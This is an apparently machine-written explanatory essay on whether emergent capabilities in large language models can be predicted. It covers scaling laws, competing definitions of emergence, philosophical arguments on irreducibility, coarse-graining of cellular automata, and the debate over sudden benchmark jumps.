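# Emergent capabilities in large language models: can they be predicted from simpler mechanisms?

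## What counts as an emergent capability, a prediction and a reduction

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. "Emergent capability" usually means something that large models can do and smaller models of similar design cannot, such as adding three-digit numbers. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, trace the word "emergent" to George Henry Lewes in 1877, and its wide recognition to a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson on how large collections of particles behave.

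The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, says that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily, and that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the leaps are. This position is more careful than the common view that emergent capabilities are unpredictable. Part of the disagreement among researchers is about words, since people use "emergent" in at least four ways and "predict" in at least three. It is also easy to mistake a good explanation of a past surprise for the ability to predict the next one. Whether an ability appears suddenly, whether anyone can explain it afterwards and whether anyone could have predicted it beforehand are separate questions.

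### How developers train a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which start out random. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that might come next. During training, an algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of tokens, and they don't program in rules of grammar or facts about the world. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes the specific abilities of a new model as "discovered, not designed".

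Training reduces a score called the loss. The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so it is zero for a probability of one, 0.69 for one half and 2.3 for one tenth. The training loss is the average over many tokens. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, which is about six per parameter per token of training text.

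This first stage, pre-training, produces a model that continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then refine it, partly through reinforcement learning, which scores the model's whole answers rather than its prediction of each next token and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from human preferences or from an automatic check that a mathematical answer is correct. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from this later stage and from extra computation when the model is used. This matters for prediction because the best-established regularities concern pre-training.

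### What a scaling law states

The most important of those regularities is the scaling law, a fitted curve that relates loss to model size, amount of data or compute. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss followed a power law, in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Each doubling of the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, provided that neither data nor training time was the bottleneck.

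Later versions add a floor that no amount of scaling removes. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula of this type to more than 400 training runs. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published figure, found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and obtained this corrected version, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

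Loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The table applies the formula to three models. Each model after the first has ten times the parameters and ten times the data of the one above it, so it needs a hundred times the compute. The last column converts the loss into the probability the model typically gives to the right token (a geometric mean).

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss | Loss above the floor | Typical probability of the right token |
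|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | 0.71 | 8% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 | 0.31 | 12% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.96 | 0.14 | 14% |

Each hundredfold increase in compute shrinks the part of the loss above the floor to 44% of its previous value. This ratio is constant because that part of the loss follows a power law, so each increase lowers the loss by a smaller absolute amount than the last.

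The formula has no term for addition, translation or any other ability. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a particular skill may affect only a small part of it. Ganguli and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare this to weather forecasting, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a given day. Henighan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, asked models of increasing size to name the first and the second president of the United States. The smallest gave no significant probability to the correct answers. Larger ones favored George Washington for both questions, and only even larger models got both right. Yet the loss on the correct answer improved smoothly as model size increased.

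### Four meanings of "emergent"

In the language-model literature, "emergent" usually refers to scale. Wei and colleagues gave the standard definition in 2022, calling an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Most writers add that the change is steep. The usual example is GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI described in 2020. Ganguli and colleagues report that versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion version 8% of the time and the 175-billion version 80%. This usage describes how performance changes with model size. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) points out that it leaves open what happens inside the model.

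Other writers call an ability emergent because its builders did not foresee it. For example, *Emergence* (2025), a survey that runs from physics to sociology, recalls that ChatGPT showed capabilities on release that some people had thought a decade away or impossible. In this usage, whether an ability is emergent depends on what the builders expected as well as on the model, and an ability can stop counting as emergent when somebody inspects the training data. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, argue that ChatGPT's plausible-looking chess moves are what one should expect, given how many chess transcripts are on the web. If "emergent" means "unforeseen", then by definition nobody foresaw emergent abilities, but it does not follow that they were unpredictable.

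Some people also call an ability emergent if nobody explicitly trained the model for it. This can mean only that developers ran no training dedicated to the task, which is easy to establish, or that the training text contained nothing from which the model could have learned it, which is extremely hard to establish. Rogers and Luccioni knew of no evidence that any ability met the stricter standard, and noted that researchers had no method for comparing test questions with training text beyond near-trivial exact matches.

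The remaining meaning comes from complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts. In this sense, a property is emergent if a few new, higher-level variables are enough to describe and predict it. The standard example is a fluid, whose flow an engineer can predict from bulk quantities such as mass and pressure without tracking the position and momentum of every molecule. Replacing many detailed variables with a few summary ones is called coarse-graining. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) want to reserve the word "emergence" for cases where researchers can point to a coarse-graining inside the network. Their best candidate in a language-type model does not involve scaling. Researchers trained a network called OthelloGPT only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had formed an internal representation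 of the board. The case is still open, because a later analysis described the same internal structure as a large "bag of heuristics", which would be much less compact than a representation of the board.

A capability can be emergent in one of these senses but not another. GPT-3's developers trained it to predict the next token, with no training dedicated to translation. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020) reports that translation quality between English and three other languages rose smoothly with model size for every pair. Translation was therefore emergent in that nobody had explicitly trained for it, but it did not appear suddenly. Arithmetic, which the same models also did without dedicated training, did appear suddenly, so it was emergent in both senses. Neither result shows whether the network contains a compact mechanism for the task. Krakauer and colleagues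 note that a computer program that works only once its last piece is in place will produce a sudden jump in performance without any new higher-level variables. Berti and colleagues likewise conclude that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense.

Researchers have not agreed on how to choose among these definitions, and *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) still describes the question of what emergence is as unresolved. The choice matters a lot for the claim that emergent capabilities cannot be predicted. The claim seems odd under the coarse-graining definition, because a good set of higher-level variables makes a complicated system easier to predict. CSET's explainer uses a looser complex-systems definition, under which a property is emergent if it is hard to infer from the individual parts. Every ability of a neural network meets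 that definition, including those that developers forecast accurately. The claim is most substantive for abilities that appear suddenly with scale.

### Ways to predict, and things to predict

A prediction has to come before the result and be specific enough to turn out wrong. The simplest way to make one is to measure several small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it. This works only if the curve keeps its shape, but it doesn't require knowing why the curve has that shape. The third row of the table above is an extrapolation, since the largest models used to fit the formula had about 16 billion parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, says that power laws often hold over large but finite ranges. When *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Hoffmann formula on runs that used more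 compute than those it was fitted to, its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. Task scores are harder to predict than loss. For abilities that appear suddenly, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) attributes this to small models all performing equally badly, which leaves no trend in their scores to extend.

A more demanding approach is to derive the result from a mechanism. The compute rule of six operations per parameter per token is a small example. As a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. Kaplan and colleagues could derive this from the network's design, and anyone can use it to calculate, without training a smaller model, that the largest model in the table would need about 1.2 × 10^24 operations.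 No comparable derivation exists for most abilities. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) reports that there is still no systematic mathematical theory of why certain capabilities appear abruptly, or of which forms of reasoning will emerge at a given scale.

Reducing an ability to simpler mechanisms means deriving it from the parts of a system and their interactions. Even a complete reduction is not a prediction if it comes after the ability has appeared. *Automation Without Understanding* describes researchers who trained a small network on modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 gives 2) and then analyzed its internals to find out what it had learned. Their account explains the result after the fact, but it would become a prediction if someone used it to state, before training a different network, what that network would learn.

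The remaining approach is to run the process and observe what happens. Fully simulating a training run would mean carrying it out, so researchers train a smaller version and assume that the larger model will resemble it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) offers some support for this assumption. Models trained on the same mix of data had a similar spread of capabilities when they reached the same loss, even if they differed in size or architecture. However, the relationship between loss and capability was not always predictable, and sometimes a lower loss went with a worse score. A small model can also stand in for a large one only at losses that the small model can reach.

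A prediction can be about whether an ability will appear, when it will appear, how strong it will be, or which of many possible abilities will appear. Success at one of these can go along with failure at another. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined Pythia, a family of language models, using ten training runs at each size that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data. At the smaller sizes, some runs learned a simple repetition task and others never did. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned it, so a forecaster could be confident about whether a model of that size would acquire the skill. When it did so still varied between runs, although larger models learned the task earlier on average.

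Capabilities also vary in strength. Accuracies of 8% and 80% at three-digit addition are both above zero, but only the higher one would be of much use. The hardest question is which abilities will appear, because there is no list of candidates and, as CSET observes, nobody can predict a capability that nobody has thought to measure.

### Explaining a behaviour by its mechanism or by selection

Biologists have long distinguished two kinds of explanation for why a bird sings. One is that singing helps a male attract a mate and hold a territory, so males that sang left more offspring. This is a selection explanation, which accounts for the behaviour by the score it raised. In evolution, that score is reproductive success. The other is that lengthening days in spring change the bird's hormone levels, and particular regions of its brain then become more active and drive the muscles of the syrinx,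 the vocal organ. This is a mechanistic explanation, which describes parts and how they interact.

Both answers can be true of the same bird, and neither can replace the other. Selection explains what singing is for, but not how the bird produces the song. Male crickets and frogs also call to attract mates, but crickets rub their wings together and frogs force air through a larynx. A biologist who knew only the benefit of calling could not have worked out which organ makes the sound.

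The training objective plays a similar role for a language model. Text on the web contains sums, so a model that adds correctly will predict that text with a lower loss. This is a reason to expect some skill at addition, but it doesn't show whether the model stores a table of answers, carries digits from column to column or uses a method no person would think of. The dispute over OthelloGPT is similar. Both sides agree that the network was trained to predict legal moves, but they disagree about whether it does so with a compact model of the board or a large collection of separate rules.

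A network that had memorized every three-digit sum would score the same on three-digit addition as one that had learned to carry, but their scores would differ on four-digit addition. The largest version of GPT-3 got about 80% of three-digit additions right and about 25% of four-digit ones. Those scores fit neither pure memorization nor a reliable carrying procedure, and no one could have predicted them from the training objective alone.

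## Whether emergent phenomena are unpredictable in principle

GPT-3's addition scores surprised people who had neither its parameters nor a full account of its training text. A stronger claim about emergent phenomena is that no amount of information would be enough to predict them. Philosophers made this claim about chemistry and life long before language models existed, and physicists and computer scientists have since made it more precise.

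### Broad's archangel, and the reply from Hempel and Oppenheim

George Henry Lewes and other nineteenth-century writers contrasted "emergents" with "resultants". *Explaining Emergence* (Emmeche, Køppe and Stjernfelt, 1997) describes a resultant as something a person could predict from its elements, and an emergent as something a person could not. Emergents are then unpredictable by definition, and the question is whether any exist.

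In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), the philosopher C. D. Broad argued that some properties of a whole could not be deduced even by someone who knew everything about its parts, including how they behave alone and in other combinations, and could carry out any calculation. He imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who knows the microscopic structure of ammonia. The archangel could work out what the gas does to the lining of the nose and to the nerves behind it, but not what ammonia smells like. Broad thought that the ordinary properties of chemical compounds might be another case. If so, someone would have to make the compound, observe it, and record the result as an additional law of nature.

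Philosophers now call this strong emergence. In *Varieties of Emergence*, David Chalmers applies the term to cases where nobody could deduce the high-level truths from the low-level ones even in principle. He contrasts it with weak emergence, where the high-level truths are merely unexpected.

Broad's chemical examples did not last long. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to calculate why two hydrogen atoms form a molecule. In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued against the emergentists that a property is unpredictable only relative to a particular theory and a particular set of facts about the parts, so it can become predictable when the theory improves. Emmeche and colleagues illustrate how such claims can fail with the example of the physiologist Johannes Müller, who held in the 1830s that no one would ever measure the speed of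 a nerve impulse. Within two decades Hermann von Helmholtz had measured it at about 30 meters per second.

Hempel and Oppenheim also expected fewer phenomena to count as emergent as science advanced, but the evidence so far is against them. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, points out that many phenomena in biology and economics can't yet be predicted from more fundamental sciences. Even if a better theory is possible, scientists may not find it soon.

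Broad's argument is weak when applied to the capabilities of a language model. A developer has every parameter of a finished network, and its score on an addition test follows from those parameters by arithmetic, without any additional law. The smell of ammonia is a hard case because it is an experience, whereas a test score is a count of right answers. Hempel and Oppenheim's reply does apply to language models. Three-digit addition is unpredictable relative to a scaling law, which has no term for it, but a better theory might predict it.

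### Anderson on reduction and reconstruction

Philip Anderson's essay "More Is Different" (1972) is often cited in support of unpredictability, but its argument differs from Broad's. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the laws of particle physics, but he denied that a physicist who knew those laws could reconstruct the world from them.

Anderson's main reason was broken symmetry. In a lump of iron, for example, the laws that govern the atoms are the same in all directions, yet below about 770°C the atoms line up magnetically in one direction, which the laws don't determine. Describing this requires the concept of magnetization, which applies to the lump and not to a single atom. According to Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008), in *More Really is Different*, Anderson went further and claimed that in infinitely large systems new principles take over that nobody could deduce from the parts.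 They describe the examples in his essay as largely speculative.

Neural networks fit the modest version of Anderson's point well. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) quotes researchers at the AI company Anthropic who said in 2023 that they understood the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not why it led to the behaviors they saw. This is good evidence that knowing the parts is not enough on its own to reconstruct the behavior of the whole. But it isn't evidence that the concepts needed to do so are out of reach, and physicists in Anderson's own field, the study of solids and liquids, have spent a century finding such concepts.

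### Weak emergence and computational irreducibility

The version of the claim that applies most directly to computers comes from the philosopher Mark Bedau. His paper *Weak Emergence* (1997) proposed an "innocent" form of emergence, common in fields such as connectionist modelling, the study of neural networks. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* defines a large-scale state of a system as weakly emergent if it can be derived from the starting state and the rules only by simulation, which means working through the interactions of the system's parts step by step.

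Tabatabaei Ghomi illustrates this with a pendulum and a pinball machine. The position of an ideal pendulum at time t is A cos(ωt), where A is the size of the swing and ω sets its speed, so its position on the thousandth swing can be calculated without working through the earlier ones. The mechanics of a pinball machine are equally well understood, but there is no such formula for the ball, so the only way to find out where it goes is to play the game or simulate it.

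A critic can object that this definition describes what people know and not the system, since nobody had a formula for the pendulum before the invention of trigonometry either. Bedau's account therefore needs a reason why some systems could never have a formula, and the physicist Stephen Wolfram offered one in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can reach its outcome with less computation than the process itself uses. Better mathematics or a better theory could not provide a shortcut for such a process.

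Applied to language models, the argument would run as follows:

1. Training a large network is computationally irreducible, so nobody can find its final parameters with much less work than the training itself takes.
2. What the network can do depends on its final parameters.
3. Therefore nobody can predict what the network will be able to do without training it.

The premise about irreducibility is plausible, though nobody has proved it for any large language model. The premise about parameters is true. But the conclusion doesn't follow from these premises, because many different sets of parameters could give a network the same ability. A forecaster may be able to predict the ability without knowing which set training will produce. Very simple systems show how this can happen.

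### One cellular automaton, worked by hand

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change together, step by step, under a fixed rule. Bedau uses such systems to illustrate weak emergence in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, and Wolfram based much of his case on the simplest ones. These consist of a single row of cells, each black or white. A cell's next color depends only on its present color and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can be colored in eight ways, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules.

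Wolfram sorted cellular automata into four classes. Those in class 1 settle into a uniform state, those in class 2 repeat, those in class 3 look random, and those in class 4 mix order with randomness. He conjectured that most automata in classes 3 and 4 are computationally irreducible.

Rule 146 belongs to class 3. A cell becomes black if it and both its neighbors are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbor is black. Otherwise it becomes white. The table shows three steps from two starting rows that differ in a single cell, with 1 for black and 0 for white. Every cell beyond the edges starts white. The spaces are only for readability.

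| Step | First row | Same row with one cell changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 111 111 111 000 | 010 111 111 111 000 |
| 1 | 001 011 111 110 100 | 100 011 111 110 100 |
| 2 | 010 001 111 100 010 | 010 101 111 100 010 |
| 3 | 101 010 111 010 101 | 000 000 111 010 101 |

By step 3 the left side of the pattern looks completely different, and no obvious formula gives the color of a chosen cell after a thousand steps. The block of black cells in the middle, however, shrinks from nine cells to seven, five and three in both columns, regardless of the changed cell.

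This follows from the rule itself, whose eight cases allow three black cells in a row only beneath five black cells in a row. A long black block therefore loses one cell from each end at every step, whatever surrounds it, and no new block of three or more can form. Simple arithmetic shows, without any simulation, that a block of 1,001 black cells shrinks to exactly 201 after 400 steps.

### From "no shortcut" to "no prediction"

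In 2004 the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld turned this kind of observation into a general procedure, an exact form of coarse-graining, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. They grouped neighboring cells into blocks, gave each block a single summary value, and looked for a new rule that would correctly predict the summary values without using the original cells.

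For rule 146 they used blocks of three cells and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. One step of the new rule corresponds to three steps of the old one. In the table above, both starting rows are summarized as 0 1 1 1 0, and both rows at step 3 as 0 0 1 0 0. The new rule is rule 128, which makes a block black only if it and both neighboring blocks were black. Rule 128 belongs to class 1, so an apparently random system has a simple and predictable large-scale description.

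The procedure worked for 240 of the 256 rules, including some in each of the four classes. It failed for 16, including rule 30, and the two physicists did not know whether the cause was a lack of computing power or something deeper. Most of the failures were in class 3, but four were in class 2, where behavior is simple. A system's apparent complexity therefore does not reliably predict whether this procedure will work on it.

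There are two reasons not to read too much into the result. The first is that nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 is the only one of the 256 rules for which Israeli and Goldenfeld accepted a proof of irreducibility. It can carry out any computation given the right starting row. They did coarse-grain rule 110 into a predictable rule, but in a way they called trivial. Rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010, so if one labels that pattern black and every other group of five cells white, the summary is all white from the first step onward, and predicting it correctly reveals almost nothing about the original cells.

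The later paper *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld, 2006) has a better example, an automaton with 14 colors that can simulate every other cellular automaton. Its designers had left part of its rule blank. When Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the blanks with an instruction to leave the cell unchanged, they could coarse-grain the system into one with four colors whose cells never change. The simplified version represents three kinds of long-lasting structure in the original and leaves out the complicated activity around them. A system can therefore be capable of any computation and still have large-scale features that are easy to predict.

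The other reason for caution is that the predictable feature may not be the one people care about. The summary of rule 146 gives no information about any pattern smaller than three black cells. If the starting row is random, only about one three-cell block in 512 will be all black after three steps, and about one in 33,000 after six. The forecast is soon just that almost no blocks are all black, which is correct but leaves out nearly everything visible on the screen.

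Israeli and Goldenfeld found a more useful summary for rule 184, a crude model of a single-lane road in which a black cell is a car that moves forward whenever the space ahead is empty. They grouped the cells in pairs and recorded only how many cars each pair contained. This produced a three-color automaton whose colors roughly correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and jams, the categories a driver would use.

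They also asked why coarse-graining works so often. It worked for about a third of the 256 rules when they used blocks of two cells and a two-color summary, but only about once in 16 million attempts on randomly chosen four-color automata. Their explanation is that a system's large-scale behavior comes from repeating one short rule many times, so it has far more structure than a random table of outcomes. They conjectured that almost every automaton becomes predictable in some respect at a large enough scale. They supported this with numerical experiments but did not prove it.

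In *Complexity is Elusive*, an article in Physical Review Focus, Wolfram called the 2004 paper useful but not very surprising. He thought the interesting question was when simple large-scale rules emerge. Gases are a familiar example. According to *Prediction* (2010), each of the roughly 10^25 molecules of air in an office follows a chaotic path, yet the temperature of the room stays predictable.

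### What irreducibility rules out for a trained network

Tabatabaei Ghomi examined several ways of making Wolfram's idea precise and concluded that each rules out only a very demanding kind of prediction. One reading relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no single method can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop, but his proof allows many methods that each work for a large class of programs. Another reading compares how quickly the required computation grows as a problem gets larger, and its guarantees hold only as time goes to infinity.

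On a third reading, a problem is irreducible if solving it exactly takes impractically long. A standard example is finding the shortest route through a list of towns. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites an estimate of 10^62 centuries for 100 towns, even for a computer that used every atom in the universe. That figure makes sense if the computer checks every possible route. But fast methods can find routes close to the shortest, which is good enough for most purposes.

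Defenders of unpredictability therefore face an awkward choice about what counts as a prediction. If a prediction has to be exact, certain and valid forever, then every natural phenomenon is unpredictable, including the orbits of the planets, and the word "emergent" no longer distinguishes some phenomena from others. If an approximate prediction counts, irreducibility no longer guarantees that prediction is impossible. Weather forecasters already treat success as a matter of degree. One standard measure, the Brier score, compares the probabilities in a forecast with what happened, and lower scores are better. Suppose two forecasters each name the right weather on six days out of ten. If one always claims to be 60% sure and the other 90% sure, the first scores 0.48 and the second 0.66. Both are far from perfect, but it would be strange to say that neither had predicted anything.

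Neural network training is too sensitive to its starting conditions for exact prediction. Havlík cites a 2021 study by Summers and Dinneen, who found that changing one starting weight by about one part in ten billion could have the same effect as choosing new values for all the starting weights. He argues from this and other evidence that nobody can derive a network's behavior analytically from the activity of its neurons, and that it is practically impossible to say when a new capability will appear. But he also says that such extreme sensitivity does not make a system unpredictable, and compares networks to the weather.

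The comparison is useful because it separates what is sensitive from what is stable. The final weights depend on small details of how training starts, but a scaling law forecasts the loss approximately without them, so it is a coarse-graining of the training process. Individual skills can be sensitive or stable. In the Pythia runs at 160 million parameters, the random seed did not affect whether a model learned the repetition task, but it did affect when. Irreducibility would be compatible with both findings, so we cannot use it to determine in advance which features of a new model will be predictable without experiments.

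Israeli and Goldenfeld showed that an irreducible process can have predictable features, but they did not show that every ability of a network is predictable. They also searched for summaries by trial and error. To test blocks of three cells, they ran a rule on all 512 possible rows of nine cells and checked whether a proposed summary was consistent. Nobody can run every possible training set through a language model, so a good summary may be hard to find even if one exists.

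### Undecidable properties of infinite systems

Gu and colleagues proved a stronger claim than Wolfram's. For some physical systems, no method can compute certain large-scale properties from the interactions of the parts, however long it runs.

Gu and colleagues study the Ising lattice, a standard model of a magnet. The lattice is a grid of "spins", each 0 or 1, that interact only with their immediate neighbors. Every arrangement of spins has an energy, and at the lowest temperature the system settles into an arrangement with the least possible energy. Gu and colleagues designed a repeating pattern of interactions for which the least-energy arrangement encodes the history of a cellular automaton. The first row of the grid represents the automaton's starting state, and each successive layer represents its next step. Some automata can run any computer program, so some lattices of this kind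 can encode the complete history of an arbitrary program.

Gu and colleagues then added blocks of spins that become all 0 or all 1 depending on the state of an automaton cell. This makes the lattice's magnetization, the proportion of spins in state 1, depend on how many cells are "alive" on average over the entire history. That average depends on what the program eventually does, and Turing proved that no method can work this out for every program. So no method can compute the magnetization of every such lattice. The same is true of several other properties that physicists care about, such as how strongly distant spins are correlated.

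The theorem still allows prediction in many cases. It rules out a method that works for every lattice, but Gu and colleagues note that many particular lattices can be solved. It also applies only to infinite lattices. They accept that most scientists would regard any finite system as computable, but reply that physicists understand finite magnets through concepts, such as phase transitions, that are exact only for infinite ones. This is a reasonable point about understanding, but it doesn't make any property of a real magnet incomputable.

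A trained network is finite, and so is any test of it. For example, there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and a developer could ask a model to add every pair and count the right answers. The training run is also finite, so undecidability doesn't prevent a developer from finding the result. It might matter for other questions, such as whether a program built around a model, with unlimited time and memory, will ever take a certain action. Even then, undecidability would rule out a method that works for all such programs, but not a correct prediction about one of them.

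A finite computation can still take as much compute as training the model, which would make it useless as a forecast. Whether a particular ability can be forecast with less compute is an open question that none of these theorems settles.

### Whether the word "emergence" explains anything

Some of the confusion comes from using "emergence" as if it were a cause. The writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized this habit in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007). Taken literally, the usual definition covers every phenomenon larger than a quark, since all arise from interactions between smaller things. Someone who learns that intelligence is "an emergent phenomenon" can make no new predictions about minds, but may feel that it has been explained. Yudkowsky suggested replacing "emergent" with "magical" in such sentences and checking whether any information is lost. He accepted the phrase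 "emerges from" when a specific model follows it, as in the claim that chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms according to quantum electrodynamics.

Defenders of the word "emergence" replied that it describes a type of explanation and was never meant to be a complete one. *Reply to The Futility of Emergence* compares it with "recursive", the word for a procedure that calls itself on smaller versions of a problem. Knowing that a sorting method is recursive doesn't tell a programmer how to write it, but it narrows the search. Similarly, calling consciousness an emergent property of the brain means that it comes from the interaction of neurons and that no single neuron has it, which could turn out to be false. Other readers pointed out that the word rules out central control. People once believed that the queen directed the work of a bee colony, so it was informative to learn that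 the order came from many bees acting separately.

A commenter on the reply showed that this definition excludes very little. No neuron weighs more than a kilogram, but a brain does, so weighing more than a kilogram would count as an emergent property of the brain. Yudkowsky had made the related complaint in 2009 that each person who defended the word gave it a different meaning.

Both sides have a point, and the difference between them matters little for prediction. Calling a language model's arithmetic emergent rules out that a programmer wrote an addition routine into it. But it doesn't help predict how large the next model must be to learn to multiply, or show that such a prediction is impossible. Doing either would require a specific account of how the ability forms.

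### Emergence as a source of better variables

Under the coarse-graining definition that Krakauer and colleagues prefer, emergence makes prediction practical. An engineer can build a bridge without quantum mechanics because classical mechanics describes large objects well enough. Economists forecast recessions, imperfectly, from unemployment and interest rates instead of following every person in the country. If a system had no emergent properties in this sense, we could predict it only by following its smallest parts.

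This is a strong reply to anyone who equates emergence with unpredictability, but it solves only part of the forecasting problem. The equations of fluid flow predict how water moves through a pipe, but not that it will freeze at 0°C, and they stop applying once it has frozen. Similarly, a good set of summary variables helps to predict a network that already works in a certain way. Forecasting a new ability may mean predicting that the network will reorganize and that new variables will be needed to describe it, which is harder.

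Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of emergence by where the complexity comes from. In "knowledge-out" systems, many simple and nearly identical parts produce complex behavior through their interactions alone. A quartz crystal, for instance, produces a voltage when squeezed because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms are arranged, and nobody designed or selected it for this property. In "knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, much of the complexity comes from the surroundings. Training adjusts each parameter of a language model separately, using a huge body of text that already contains facts, rules and worked examples.

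The distinction weakens the popular comparison between sudden jumps in benchmark scores and the freezing of water. Temperature is a single quantity, and the water molecules stay the same as it falls. A language model's scale combines the number of parameters with the amount of training text, and that text has its own elaborate structure. This is one reason Krakauer and colleagues want evidence from inside the network as well as scores. They add that the more information language already contains about the world, the weaker the case for calling a model's abilities emergent.

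The properties of a quartz crystal can in principle be predicted from its atoms and the forces between them, but the design and size of a language model's network leave out most of the information needed to predict what the model can do. OthelloGPT uses the same kind of network as GPT-3, but it cannot write a sentence because it learned only from Othello moves. Predicting what a larger language model will be able to do therefore requires accounting for the content of its training text, which may run to trillions of tokens that no person has read.

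## Sudden jumps across model sizes and the dispute over how they were scored

Researchers usually test a language model's abilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Between 2020 and 2022, several companies trained families of models that shared a design but differed in size, ran the same benchmarks on each model, and plotted the scores against size. Some of the curves stayed flat for most of their length and then rose steeply. Much of the belief that emergent abilities are unpredictable comes from these graphs. Critics soon asked whether the jumps came from the models or from the way researchers had scored the answers.

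### The first reports of jumps

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* contrasts the smooth fall in loss with abrupt changes in several particular skills, including GPT-3's three-digit addition. Another example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, on which guessing scores 25%. Every version of DeepMind's Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%. In a family of Google models that wrote computer programs, the share of programs that solved the given problem rose from 6% to 13% when the model doubled in size, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

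In the same year, a large group of researchers released BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. According to Berti and colleagues, its organizers rated each task for "linearity" and for "breakthroughness", which was high when performance jumped at some scale. Naming chemical elements and detecting figures of speech both had high breakthroughness. The organizers also noticed that the jumps disappeared under smoother metrics that gave partial credit, so the main objection to emergent abilities dates back to the first large survey of them.

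Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, grouped these cases under what became the standard definition of an emergent ability. Scores stay near chance up to some threshold of scale, then rise well above chance. The table lists some of their examples and the scale at which each ability appeared.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
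|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU, average of all subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common false answers) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

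Word in Context is a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, the largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance, and neither did Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained with somewhat more compute. Scores had stayed flat across GPT-3's model sizes, and its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was at fault. They suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM with about eight times the compute of the largest GPT-3 model, and it scored above chance with the same basic design as GPT-3.

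The definition includes a claim about prediction. Wei and colleagues reason that if an ability is absent from small models, nobody can predict it by extrapolating those models' scores. That is true, but it covers only one method of forecasting and leaves open whether the ability could have been predicted from some other measurement of the same models.

They also looked for a pattern in which tasks jump. Two of them sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand into those that improved smoothly, those that jumped and those on which every model was still guessing. About 40 tasks fitted none of these groups. They found no clear trend. Tasks involving analogies and word senses jumped relatively often, while arithmetic and mathematics tasks, the source of the most famous examples, jumped relatively rarely. In 2022, knowing only the type of task would have been little help in predicting whether its score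 would jump.

### How little a few model sizes can show

GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose sharply between the models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, but OpenAI trained no models in between. The larger model used more than 13 times the compute of the smaller one, and either a steady rise or a sudden jump within that range could produce the same two scores. The gap is wider for Gopher on MMLU, where the second-largest model compared had 7 billion parameters and the largest had 280 billion.

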